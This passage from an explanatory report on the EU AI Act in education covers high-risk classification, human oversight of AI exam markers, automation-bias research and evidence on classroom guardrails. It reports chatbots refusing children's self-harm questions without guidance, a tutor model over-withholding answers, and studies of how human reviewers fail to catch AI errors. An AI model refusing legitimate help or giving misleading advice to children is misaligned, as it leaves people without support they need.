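However, the duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A well-drafted exclusion therefore helps keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class, and it also leaves a school that ignores it to prove compliance without the supplier's help. If the supplier's marketing contradicts the exclusion, the school has a good argument that exam marking was always part of the intended purpose and that the supplier was the provider from the start.

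A company that builds its own essay marker on another company's model is in a better position if it makes arrangements with that supplier early. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the marker's provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The provision makes no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, though such a supplier is unlikely to sign an agreement that assumes such use.

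### How a safety feature can make a product high-risk

Adding an AI safety feature to a product can put the AI system in the high-risk class rather than keep it out. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a lift or a toy, and those laws require third-party assessment of the product. An AI system that is itself such a product can also be high-risk.

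A component is a safety component if it has a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component with some other purpose also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property.

In a vocational college workshop, an AI camera that stops a robot arm when a student steps too close has a safety function, and the European Commission uses a similar system as an example of a safety component. If the robot also meets the third-party condition, the camera is high-risk. An AI program that only forecasts how many parts the robot will make that week would not be high-risk unless its failure could hurt someone. Adding the camera makes the robot safer but also gives the manufacturer more duties.

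The second way covers components whose purpose is not safety. The Commission gives the example of AI that makes a gas boiler burn fuel more efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst a fault could cause is a cold house or a higher bill.

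In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council added the definition of a safety function to the Act. They also specified that AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside assessment only because it might interfere with radio signals no longer meets the third-party assessment condition. These changes narrow the high-risk class, but none of them exempts a safety feature for being well designed.

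The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The robot's camera can still be high-risk, but most of its detailed requirements will come from the EU's machinery law. The Commission must update that law with rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

Manufacturers cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by choosing self-assessment. Some product laws normally require assessment by a notified body but let manufacturers assess their own products if they fully apply harmonised standards. Such a product still counts as one that requires third-party assessment, so its AI safety component remains high-risk. The manufacturer can still use self-assessment if it also applies standards or official specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

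If a talking toy's AI only recommends songs, the Commission would not consider it a safety component. An AI filter that stops the toy from encouraging a child to do something dangerous would probably have a safety function, and could make the system high-risk if the toy also met the third-party condition. The same filter in an essay marker would not trigger the safety-component rule, because Annex I does not cover exam software. The essay marker is high-risk with or without the filter, because its purpose is to evaluate what pupils have learned.

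## Whether human oversight can be built into a system

An exam-marking system remains high-risk even if a teacher must approve its marks, and its provider must design it for human oversight. The provider can build in the means of oversight, such as a screen that withholds every mark until a teacher confirms it, but cannot ensure through design that the teacher reads the essay, knows the subject and has time to disagree. In experiments, teachers and other reviewers have often left machine errors uncorrected, even when the interface allowed them to make corrections freely.

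### What Article 14 requires

Article 14, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires human oversight to be effective while the system is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. A teacher's review is therefore meant to catch risks that better data and testing could not remove.

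The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures before sale for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the essay marker, the approval screen is built in, while the education authority would apply any rule that no examiner reviews more than forty essays a day. The provider must describe the measures in the instructions for use.

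Article 14 also lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the essay marker.

| Overseers must be able to | What the vendor can build | What it cannot build |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot anomalies | Error rates for each language on the marking screen | Training, and time to use the figures |
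| Remain aware that they may rely on the output too much | A warning or an enforced pause | Attention at the end of a long day |
| Interpret the output correctly | A breakdown of the mark by criterion | Knowledge of history and of both languages |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to change any mark | A manager who accepts the changes |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop button that holds back unreleased marks | Someone willing to press it in exam season |

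Only for remote biometric identification must two competent people separately verify a result before anyone acts on it. One overseer is enough for exam marking. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people to this task and give them authority and support.

The second item in the table concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too heavily, on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act's provision on this bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias but does not expressly require anyone to reduce it. Because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, they argue that the provider's measures must make over-reliance less likely, and that a line of small print saying "AI can make mistakes" is not enough.

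Even on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, the provider controls only some of the causes of the bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides the workload, training and working conditions. They think the deployer has a matching duty to make its staff aware of the bias, as far as it controls the causes. Article 26 does not mention the bias, so a school could dispute this duty.

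### What a click can prove

An approval step can guarantee that somebody clicked "approve" before the system released a mark, and a working stop button can prevent any more marks from going out once someone presses it. But the approval log will look the same whether or not the teacher read the essay.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) draws on earlier research that set four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (an exhausted teacher has less of it), and the motivation to do the job properly. An interface can supply most of the power and some of the knowledge, but it has much less influence over fatigue and motivation.

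Existing checklists mostly cover the parts of oversight that an interface can supply. Under human agency and oversight, Buscemi and colleagues list seven verification activities, including checks for a manual override and for tamper-evident logs. They classify all seven as controls rather than tests. One is a check that operators can supervise the system and intervene, but none measures how many errors operators catch.

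### Earlier evidence and Green's criticism

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation and other fields long before chatbots existed. They distinguished errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed this research alongside 41 policy documents that called for human oversight. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

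Green's second criticism was that these policies make faulty systems look safe. An agency can praise the software for being more accurate than its staff, then point to staff review when someone questions the software. If a wrong decision gets through, the front-line employee who approved it gets the blame, despite having had no say in the system's design or purchase.

The AI Act addresses some of Green's concerns. It requires the provider to reduce risks by means other than human oversight as well, and it requires that oversight to be effective, a standard that many of the policies he surveyed left undefined. But he also cited research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. If the same is true of marking, making teachers aware of the bias will do little to reduce it.

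### Experiments with teachers

The most direct evidence on marking comes from Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. This mark was always wrong. A list of which of the five answers were correct made clear that the exercise deserved 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

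When the original mark was three points too low, the teachers' own marks were still off from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they believed a colleague had given the original mark, and 1.6 points if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points to the error, or 22%. When the original mark was three points too high, the remaining error was 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that is not statistically significant.

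The error that remained in every group matters more than the label. Even with the correct answers identified for them, teachers gave marks that were wrong by roughly half to two-thirds of the original three-point error. No group marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion. In real marking, teachers have no list of correct answers like this one, which should make errors harder to find, although they may take more care over a real pupil than over a survey.

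The AI label most clearly affected teachers under 51 and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. The most enthusiastic users of AI may not be the best people for a head teacher to choose to oversee it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. They made the AI's advice wrong on 4 of every 20 items. On those items, the trained tutors made the wrong judgement 52% of the time without AI, 66% when they saw the AI's verdict, and 75% when the AI also gave written reasons. So an explanation, which a vendor might offer as an oversight feature, can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

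The tutors' overall accuracy was about 70% with or without the AI's verdict, because the AI's correct advice offset its errors. The AI alone was right 80% of the time. Tutors who saw the verdict did worse than that partly because experienced tutors also overrode correct advice, and a marking system would record those overrides as active oversight.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a trial in an economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. A language model judged whether each essay met each item in the marking guide, and the teaching assistants could reverse its judgements. They agreed with the model 88.7% of the time. An expert checked 2,100 of the model's judgements and found that 84.6% were right.

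If the expert's sample is typical, the model was wrong 15.4% of the time, but the assistants changed only 11.3% of its judgements. Even if every change was correct, they left more than a quarter of its errors in place. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single expert, and the assistants disagreed about how to read the marking guide. Assistants who used the tool marked more consistently, and their students wrote better second drafts, as measured by an AI scorer. The tool did not save the assistants any time.

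Results from other fields are mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that, like a wrong essay mark, caused no visible failure. But in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors. Checking one legal requirement at a time may have helped them, though the Greek teachers also had an itemised list.

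### A teacher with 150 essays

Suppose a teacher has to approve 150 AI-marked essays in an hour, which gives her 24 seconds for each. If each essay is 500 words long and she reads 250 words a minute, she can read about a fifth of it. Reading them all in full would take five hours, plus the time needed to consider the marks.

Suppose also that the AI gets 8% of the marks wrong, which is 12 essays. The number of wrong marks after her review depends on how many she catches and how many correct marks she spoils:

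wrong marks = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) + *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *N* is the number of essays, *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of errors she corrects, and *f* is the share of correct marks she changes. In the table, *f* is 2%. All the figures are invented.

| Share of errors she corrects | AI errors that pass | Wrong marks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 11.8 |
| 50% | 6 | 8.8 |
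| 75% | 3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 4.0 |

At a detection rate of 25%, the teacher corrects three wrong marks and makes nearly three right ones wrong, so her review achieves almost nothing. The log still shows 150 approved marks and about six changes, which makes it look as if she is using her judgement.

Faas and colleagues set up a similar situation in four workshops of three people each. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 short test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others focused on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistake they expected from the AI, and felt better about the work. The researchers were studying how people experience oversight, so the workshops do not show which approach catches the most errors.

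Concentrating human review on certain essays could help if the AI's errors cluster there. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) compared AI and expert marks on two biology questions answered by about 800 high-school students. The AI agreed well with the expert on very good and very poor answers, but less well on middling ones. A second human expert's marks did not show the same dip in agreement.

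Suppose that 30 of the 150 essays are middling and contain 8 of the 12 errors. If the teacher spends her hour on those 30, she has two minutes for each. If she now corrects 75% of the errors in them, she fixes 6, and 6 wrong marks remain instead of 9. But nobody checks the other 120 essays, four of which have the wrong mark. The software would also have to use its own marks to pick out the middling essays, so she might never see a good essay that it badly misjudged.

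### Designs that make reviewers think

People who believe design can help can fairly reply to Green that most approval screens make agreement the easiest option but could be designed not to. One proposal is to show the teacher the AI's mark only after she has entered her own. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which such measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed.

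*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports hiding the AI's answer from human reviewers. On 122 items where the AI had low confidence, seeing its suggestions made people more accurate only when it was right, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer. Similarly, before seeing the proposed mark, an examiner could decide whether an essay uses its sources well.

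Some courses already work in this order. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants finished grading before they saw the AI's draft feedback, because the instructors feared over-reliance. The Michigan assistants also said, while the researchers were planning their tool, that they wanted to judge first. But the teacher then marks every essay herself, so the AI saves her little or no marking time. Using the AI as a second marker might improve accuracy, but most vendors don't sell it for that purpose.

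Pauses are a simpler measure. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) made users wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's advice whenever their trust in it was above 8 out of 10. This reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice when trust was low, did not help much. A ten-second pause on every essay would take up 25 minutes of the hour the teacher has for her 150 essays, and she might not use that time to check the AI's work.

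The evidence for making reviewers give reasons is weaker. *Engaging with AI* (2025), the closest test, found that reflective questions prompted users to think more critically, but users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. If a teacher must write a justification to change a mark but can approve one with a click, the requirement discourages the disagreement it is supposed to support.

Of these features, only seeded test cases directly measure how well oversight works. The system puts a few essays with deliberately wrong marks into the teacher's queue and records whether she corrects them, which shows whether she is paying attention. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for scientific reasoning, which is to establish the right answer independently, introduce one known error, and see whether the reviewer can locate it. The procedure has not been tried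 on teachers approving marks, and they might resent it or learn to recognise the planted essays.

### Evidence that oversight works in use

The most useful figures would be the two in the worked example, the share of errors that reviewers correct and the share of correct marks that they change to wrong ones. The vendor could measure both before sale by hiring teachers to review essays seeded with marking errors, and report the results in the technical documentation. The results would hold only for similar conditions. Teachers who correct 80% of errors when they have four minutes per essay may correct far fewer when they have 24 seconds, so the education authority would need to repeat the test with its own examiners and deadlines.

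One teacher's results are too few to measure her detection rate precisely. If she corrects 6 of 12 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. If a group of examiners corrects 100 of 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%. The authority should also report separate figures for each language, and for marks that are too harsh and marks that are too generous, since the Greek experiment suggests that teachers are more willing to accept harshness from an AI. The software would have to restore the correct mark on every planted essay before any pupil saw it.

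Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody anticipated. To find others, two examiners who have not seen the AI's marks could re-mark a random sample of approved essays. This would also address Laux and Ruschemeier's point that nobody can prove a reviewer was biased without knowing the right answer. Examiners do not always agree on an essay, but their agreed mark is a better benchmark than the AI's.

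Logs can add to this evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the times of reviewers' decisions for signs of inattention. A run of approvals 24 seconds apart would be hard to defend for 500-word essays. The number of changes reviewers make is less informative, because a low figure may mean that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers are not paying attention.

An examiner in the bilingual region who sees one essay at a time would not notice that the model gets 24% of minority-language essays wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) deals with this kind of problem in a hiring example by dividing the work. Some staff check individual cases, others watch for trends across groups of applicants, and a compliance team decides whether the problems they report are unfair. The region could show that it had a similar arrangement by naming the people responsible and giving an example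 of a problem that one of them found and the others acted on.

Green would require public bodies to publish evidence that human oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt a system. The AI Act requires less, and little such evidence is available for marking. A registered experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, aims to measure whether schoolteachers accept correct AI marks and reject incorrect ones, but it uses short invented cases in an online survey. Article 14 sets no minimum error-detection rate, so the vendor and the authority would have to choose one. They would also have to decide before the exam season what to do if examiners fall below it, such as giving them fewer essays or going back to marking by hand.

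## How well built-in guardrails work in education

Treating safe design as compliance makes sense only if the design keeps working in schools where the vendor never tested it. The best evidence for safe design comes from Turkey, where a chatbot designed to give hints avoided a learning loss that a plain chatbot caused. Results for content filters and automated markers are more uneven, varying with the pupil's language, the institution, the model version and whether the software has any indication that the user is a child.

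### The experiment in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two maths tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a trial of nearly a thousand pupils at one large high school. The trial ran in the autumn 2023 term in about fifty classes across three grades. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

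The classes differed only in the help that pupils had during practice:

- The control classes had their textbooks and notes.
- The GPT Base classes also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, with instructions to help the pupil solve the current problem.
- The GPT Tutor classes had the same chat window, but its instructions told the model to give hints and never the full solution. They also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, written by teachers.

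The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* gives the results, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades and other factors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control average | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base compared with control | +0.137 (48% better) | −0.054 (17% worse) |
| GPT Tutor compared with control | +0.361 (127% better) | −0.004 (no detectable difference) |

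The researchers asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But its faulty reasoning on a practice problem did not measurably lower pupils' scores on the matching exam problem, so wrong answers were probably not the main cause of the loss. Pupils using GPT Base mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer, and the researchers concluded that pupils were using it as a "crutch". Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but pupils can still copy their answers.

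This strongly supports the value of design. Both tutors ran on the same model, and the safeguards in one of them removed a harm that the researchers had measured. However, GPT Tutor combined the hint rule with the teachers' solutions, and the experiment did not test them separately, so a vendor that copied only the hint rule could not count on the same result. It is also somewhat uncertain how much of the harm disappeared. In a simpler, preregistered comparison, the 95% interval for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam ran from −0.030 to +0.018, or from about 9% worse than the control classes to 6% better.

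The classroom setting was also a safeguard, because a teacher and another member of staff made sure that pupils opened no other website. A pupil at home who gets only a hint can ask a different chatbot. The pupils were also fairly privileged. Of the 839 in the main analysis, 77% had two parents with college degrees and 62% had a private tutor. The researchers found little sign that the effect on the exam depended on earlier grades, private tutoring or study time, but they did not compare pupils by disability or home language. They also did not test automated marking, since human graders marked all the papers.

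Pupils were bad at noticing the harm. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam than the control group. A vendor that monitored its product through satisfaction surveys would have missed the problem.

Later work broadly agrees with the experiment. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI-supported mentoring helped disadvantaged pupils manage their own learning when its design prevented the AI from giving answers, and calls for tests in other subjects and schools.

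The guardrail with the best evidence in education is therefore part of a practice tutor that awards no grades. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, that tutor would probably not need a conformity assessment.

### A tutor whose every message had a human check

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, drafted 3,617 messages. Human tutors had to approve, edit or replace each message before the pupil saw it, and they approved 74.4% unchanged.

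The researchers found no harmful content and five factual errors, an error rate of about 0.1%. The true number may be higher, because their systematic review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. It would have missed any error that a tutor overlooked and approved, and teachers do overlook errors when they review AI marks.

The more common fault was too much caution about giving answers. In 44.3% of their edits, tutors changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Some pupils became frustrated and lost interest. A rule that withholds answers can therefore fail by giving an answer too early or by holding a pupil back too long, and a vendor should measure both.

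### Filters and chatbots for younger children

In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested how chatbots answer children aged 7 to 11. They wrote 500 questions on subjects such as bullying, sex, self-harm and online privacy, and put them to 13 models. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for safety, age suitability, emotional support and similar qualities.

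When nothing in the question suggested a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Adding one instruction that said the user was aged 7 to 11 raised every model's score above 3.8 and the best model's to 4.98. This design feature is simple and effective, and a school product can use it easily because the school already knows its pupils' ages.

A product sold directly to families may have to guess a user's age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tested models that judge age from speech. A speaker passed as 13 or older only if the model both estimated an age in that range and answered "yes" to a direct question. In one part of the study, 23.6% of children got past the Nemotron model at least once, and in another, 14.3% got past Gemini. A third model, gpt-audio, never gave an estimate, so the rule would have treated all its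 users as children and blocked every adult.

Refusals cause a similar problem when scoring a filter. Arif and colleagues found that 13.5% of answers to questions with no sign of a child escalated the matter inappropriately or enabled something unsafe, while 25.1% refused without offering any guidance. For questions about self-harm, 83.8% of answers were refusals without adequate guidance. A test that counted every refusal as a success would pass those answers. The child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) considered some refusals harmful in themselves, and the paper warns that rewarding high refusal rates could encourage them.

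Some bad advice also looks harmless, so a filter that looks for dangerous words would let it through. Of 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might be hurting them, 24.6% told the child to turn to a parent or family member without qualification, and only 30.8% clearly recommended an adult outside the situation.

The scores have limits because they come from one AI judge that the researchers did not calibrate against experts' scores. They also trained a smaller guard model to imitate this judge, and it gave exactly the same score 79.7% of the time. This agreement does not show how often either model is right about a child's safety.

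### Differences between languages

Arif and colleagues also translated their questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Answers in Urdu scored significantly lower than those in the other languages, including English, and small models had the largest drops. Several stronger models, however, did at least as well in Urdu as in English. A vendor therefore cannot assume that it knows how well its filter works in a second language from how well it works in the first.

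*AfriGuard* (2026) compared how often models refused unsafe prompts in ten African languages and in English translation. The models generally refused more often in English, but the size of the gap depended partly on the measuring tool. The researchers' own evaluator counted more refusals in the African languages than a standard one did. The researchers suggest this was partly because their evaluator could process longer texts without cutting them off.

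*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused 28.2% of a set of Kazakh safety prompts. It refused only 5.5% of prompts about family and 8.8% of those about academic pressure, but many of these prompts were written from the viewpoint of a young person asking for help, so answering was often right. The 17.6% refusal rate for sexual content is more worrying.

None of these is an official EU language. The gaps could be smaller for Catalan or Estonian, but only a test in each language would show whether they are.

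### The cost of false alarms

MagicSchool, an American company whose AI products millions of teachers use, has been unusually frank in publishing figures on false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 AI evaluators that check chatbot output afterwards for problems such as mishandled crises, discriminatory framing and factual errors. Separate company software moderates conversations as they happen.

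On 2,482 invented test cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, and 99.4% of them were false. The company then softened the instructions and, for most evaluators, ran the judge several times and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. These changes cut the total to 88 flags and increased the number of real ones from 24 to 43. The revised evaluators also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of deliberately severe failures.

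Most of a filter's alerts are false alarms because harmful messages are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful messages while wrongly flagging 1% of safe ones. In a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. A teacher who received those alerts would soon stop reading them.

Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they adjusted the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases they used to report the results, so the evaluators may do worse on new ones. They did not compare error rates between demographic groups or check whether the evaluators for reading level and writing style work less well on text adapted for English learners or for accessibility. A school with many pupils who need such text therefore can't tell from these figures how well the evaluators would work there.

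### Automated marking at three universities

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent test of whether automated marking carries over from one institution to another. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. They used 153 assignments to choose the best prompt for each model and the other 608 to measure agreement with the human marks.

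The main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. The best result was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model was best everywhere. GPT-5.4 was the strongest single model at Cambridge and the weakest at Manchester Metropolitan on this measure. A vendor that tested it only at Cambridge would have had a misleadingly good result to show other universities.

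Human markers also disagree with each other. In earlier studies of comparable work, the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. GPT-5.4's rank correlation with the human marks at Cambridge was 0.67, within that range, but at the other two universities the models' correlations were near or below 0.47.

All three models gave the weakest assignments too many marks and the strongest too few, so averaging their marks did not solve the problem. The models' ratings of their own confidence were uninformative, which is a problem for the essay marker in the bilingual region, whose main safeguard is to send low-confidence marks to an examiner. The models had no marked examples to learn from, so a vendor that trained a model on local essays might do better, but it would have to show this at each kind of school it sells to.

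Earlier systems have similar trouble with new material. According to *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), the best automated scorers on public data sets of short answers combine several models, each tuned to a single exam question, so they do not transfer to others. Small changes in wording or punctuation can also change the score.

Evidence on bias is mixed. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of risks in education, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different marks depending on how the pupil's race, social class and type of school were described. A vendor could remove these details before the model marks the essay, and could easily prove that it had done so. But *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models picked up demographic cues from writing style alone, so removing the details would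 not prove that the marking is fair.

By contrast, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no bias by language, gender or task in models that score French essays for language certificates. On essays where human raters disagreed, the models relied on linguistic features, while the humans seemed to use other information as well. A carefully developed scoring model can evidently pass a fairness test, but the vendor of another model would need to test it separately.

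Disability has received much less attention. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models cannot yet mark school-leaving essays on their own. It adds that an automated system must account for the special marking criteria for some disabled pupils, but its conclusions give no error rate for these pupils. A vendor claiming that its marking system is fair to dyslexic pupils would probably have to collect the evidence itself.

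### What a test with no failures can prove

A vendor may report that its filter passed every test. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. Suppose the filter fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other times. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

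(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials with no failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures per million messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,617 | 0.08% | about 830 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The third row is the number of messages that LearnLM drafted in the UK trial. Even if every message was harmless, the true rate of harmful drafts could be as high as about one in 1,200. This assumes the messages were independent, but they came from conversations with at most 74 pupils, and messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other. Counting pupils instead of messages gives a much weaker result. Even if none of 74 pupils' conversations contained a harmful draft, the share of pupils who would encounter one could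 be as high as 3/74, or about 4%.

The same caution applies to MagicSchool's perfect score on severe failures. Each evaluator had between 12 and 79 cases. Rohlfs and colleagues calculate that the true detection rate could be as low as 73.5% for an evaluator that caught 12 out of 12, and as low as 95.4% for the student safety evaluator, which caught 79 out of 79. Their interval allows for error on both sides, so it is slightly wider than the one the 3/*n* rule gives.

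### Why the result may not hold at another school

The 3/*n* bound applies only to new cases that resemble the tested ones, so a vendor can calculate it correctly and still have little idea how its filter will perform on other cases.

Pupils at the new school may write differently, use another language or ask about other things. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) note in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that small changes in the data can cause large drops in an AI system's performance. For example, a filter tested on teenagers who type in full sentences may misread pupils at a vocational college who mix slang with the names of tools and chemicals. It could miss a cry for help or block an ordinary question about welding.

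Conversations can also run longer than most tests. When Arif and colleagues simulated a child asking five questions in a row, the quality of many models' answers declined, with average worst drops of up to 0.959 points on the five-point scale. The models mostly became less supportive and gave more generic refusals, rather than producing more harmful content. Giving them the child's age improved their scores but did not significantly slow the decline. A pupil might exchange fifty messages with a homework chatbot in an evening, and a test of single answers shows little about how the chatbot will respond by the end.

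A model update can change the results even if nobody touches the filter. When a supplier upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a single day, although the products being evaluated had not become less accurate. Upgrading a chatbot is more dangerous, because the new model may phrase bad advice in ways that the old filter does not recognise, and alerts would then fall rather than rise. The vendor therefore has to test the new model and the filter together. Bisconti and Galisai accept that a full evaluation after every change could cost too much, so they suggest deciding in advance which changes require one.

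The same model can also give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once does not guarantee that it will pass again. Bisconti and Galisai recommend reporting confidence intervals and the variation between repeated runs.

The most serious failures may be too rare to measure in everyday use. MagicSchool invented its severe cases because real ones did not occur often enough to test the evaluators. Invented cases help find weaknesses, but they cannot be used to estimate how often pupils will encounter a failure.

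### Constraints that can be checked and filters that can only be sampled

These problems affect some safety features more than others. If an essay marker has no permission to open pupils' files, an engineer can confirm this by checking the permissions of every account the software uses. The result does not depend on what a pupil writes, in which language, or which model the vendor installs later. It could still change if someone altered the permissions, so the vendor has to check them again after changes to the system. A filter that uses a learned model to recognise harmful text has no equivalent list to inspect, so the vendor can only test it on examples and estimate how often it fails.

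| Feature | How a vendor can test it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No access to pupils' files | Inspect every permission and connection | Whether staff paste personal details into the chat |
| No mark released without a teacher's confirmation | Check every route to the gradebook | Whether the teacher read the essay |
| Pupil's age supplied by the school register | Compare the setting with the register | Whether the answers suit a child of that age |
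| Harmful-content filter | Sample conversations in each language and age group | Misses and false alarms in untested cases |
| Instruction to give hints only | Sample conversations and measure later learning | Whether it holds in long conversations and other subjects |
| Automated mark | Compare with examiners' marks on a sample of essays | Accuracy for other schools, questions and groups |

Vendors can sometimes choose between the two kinds of feature. To keep a history tutor from discussing a pupil's medical record, a vendor could train a filter to spot medical details or never give the tutor the record. Withholding information is easier to verify and usually safer, but it does not work for every risk. A vendor can easily verify that a maths tutor has no answer key, but a capable model can solve the problem itself, so the vendor still has to rely on the model to follow the instruction to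 give only hints.

A hard constraint can also limit the damage from a learned component. The essay marker's vendor could make the software send every failing mark to an examiner, and prove that it always does. No pupil would then fail on the AI's judgement alone. But the rule would not help a strong pupil who passes with a mark several points too low. All three models made this kind of error at the British universities.

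## What happens when safety claims are checked

A school can rarely inspect an essay-marking tool's permissions or run thousands of test conversations through its filter, so it usually relies on what the supplier tells it. Outsiders who have checked such claims have often found that the evidence was narrower than the claim or unavailable outside the company. But in one Dutch case, the evidence cleared the university that used the software, at least with respect to one student.

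Regulators mostly investigate claims that somebody already disputes, and they rarely examine suppliers whose figures are accurate. The best-known cases therefore show how claims go wrong and how people find out, but not what share of all safety claims are false.

### From a claim to an audit

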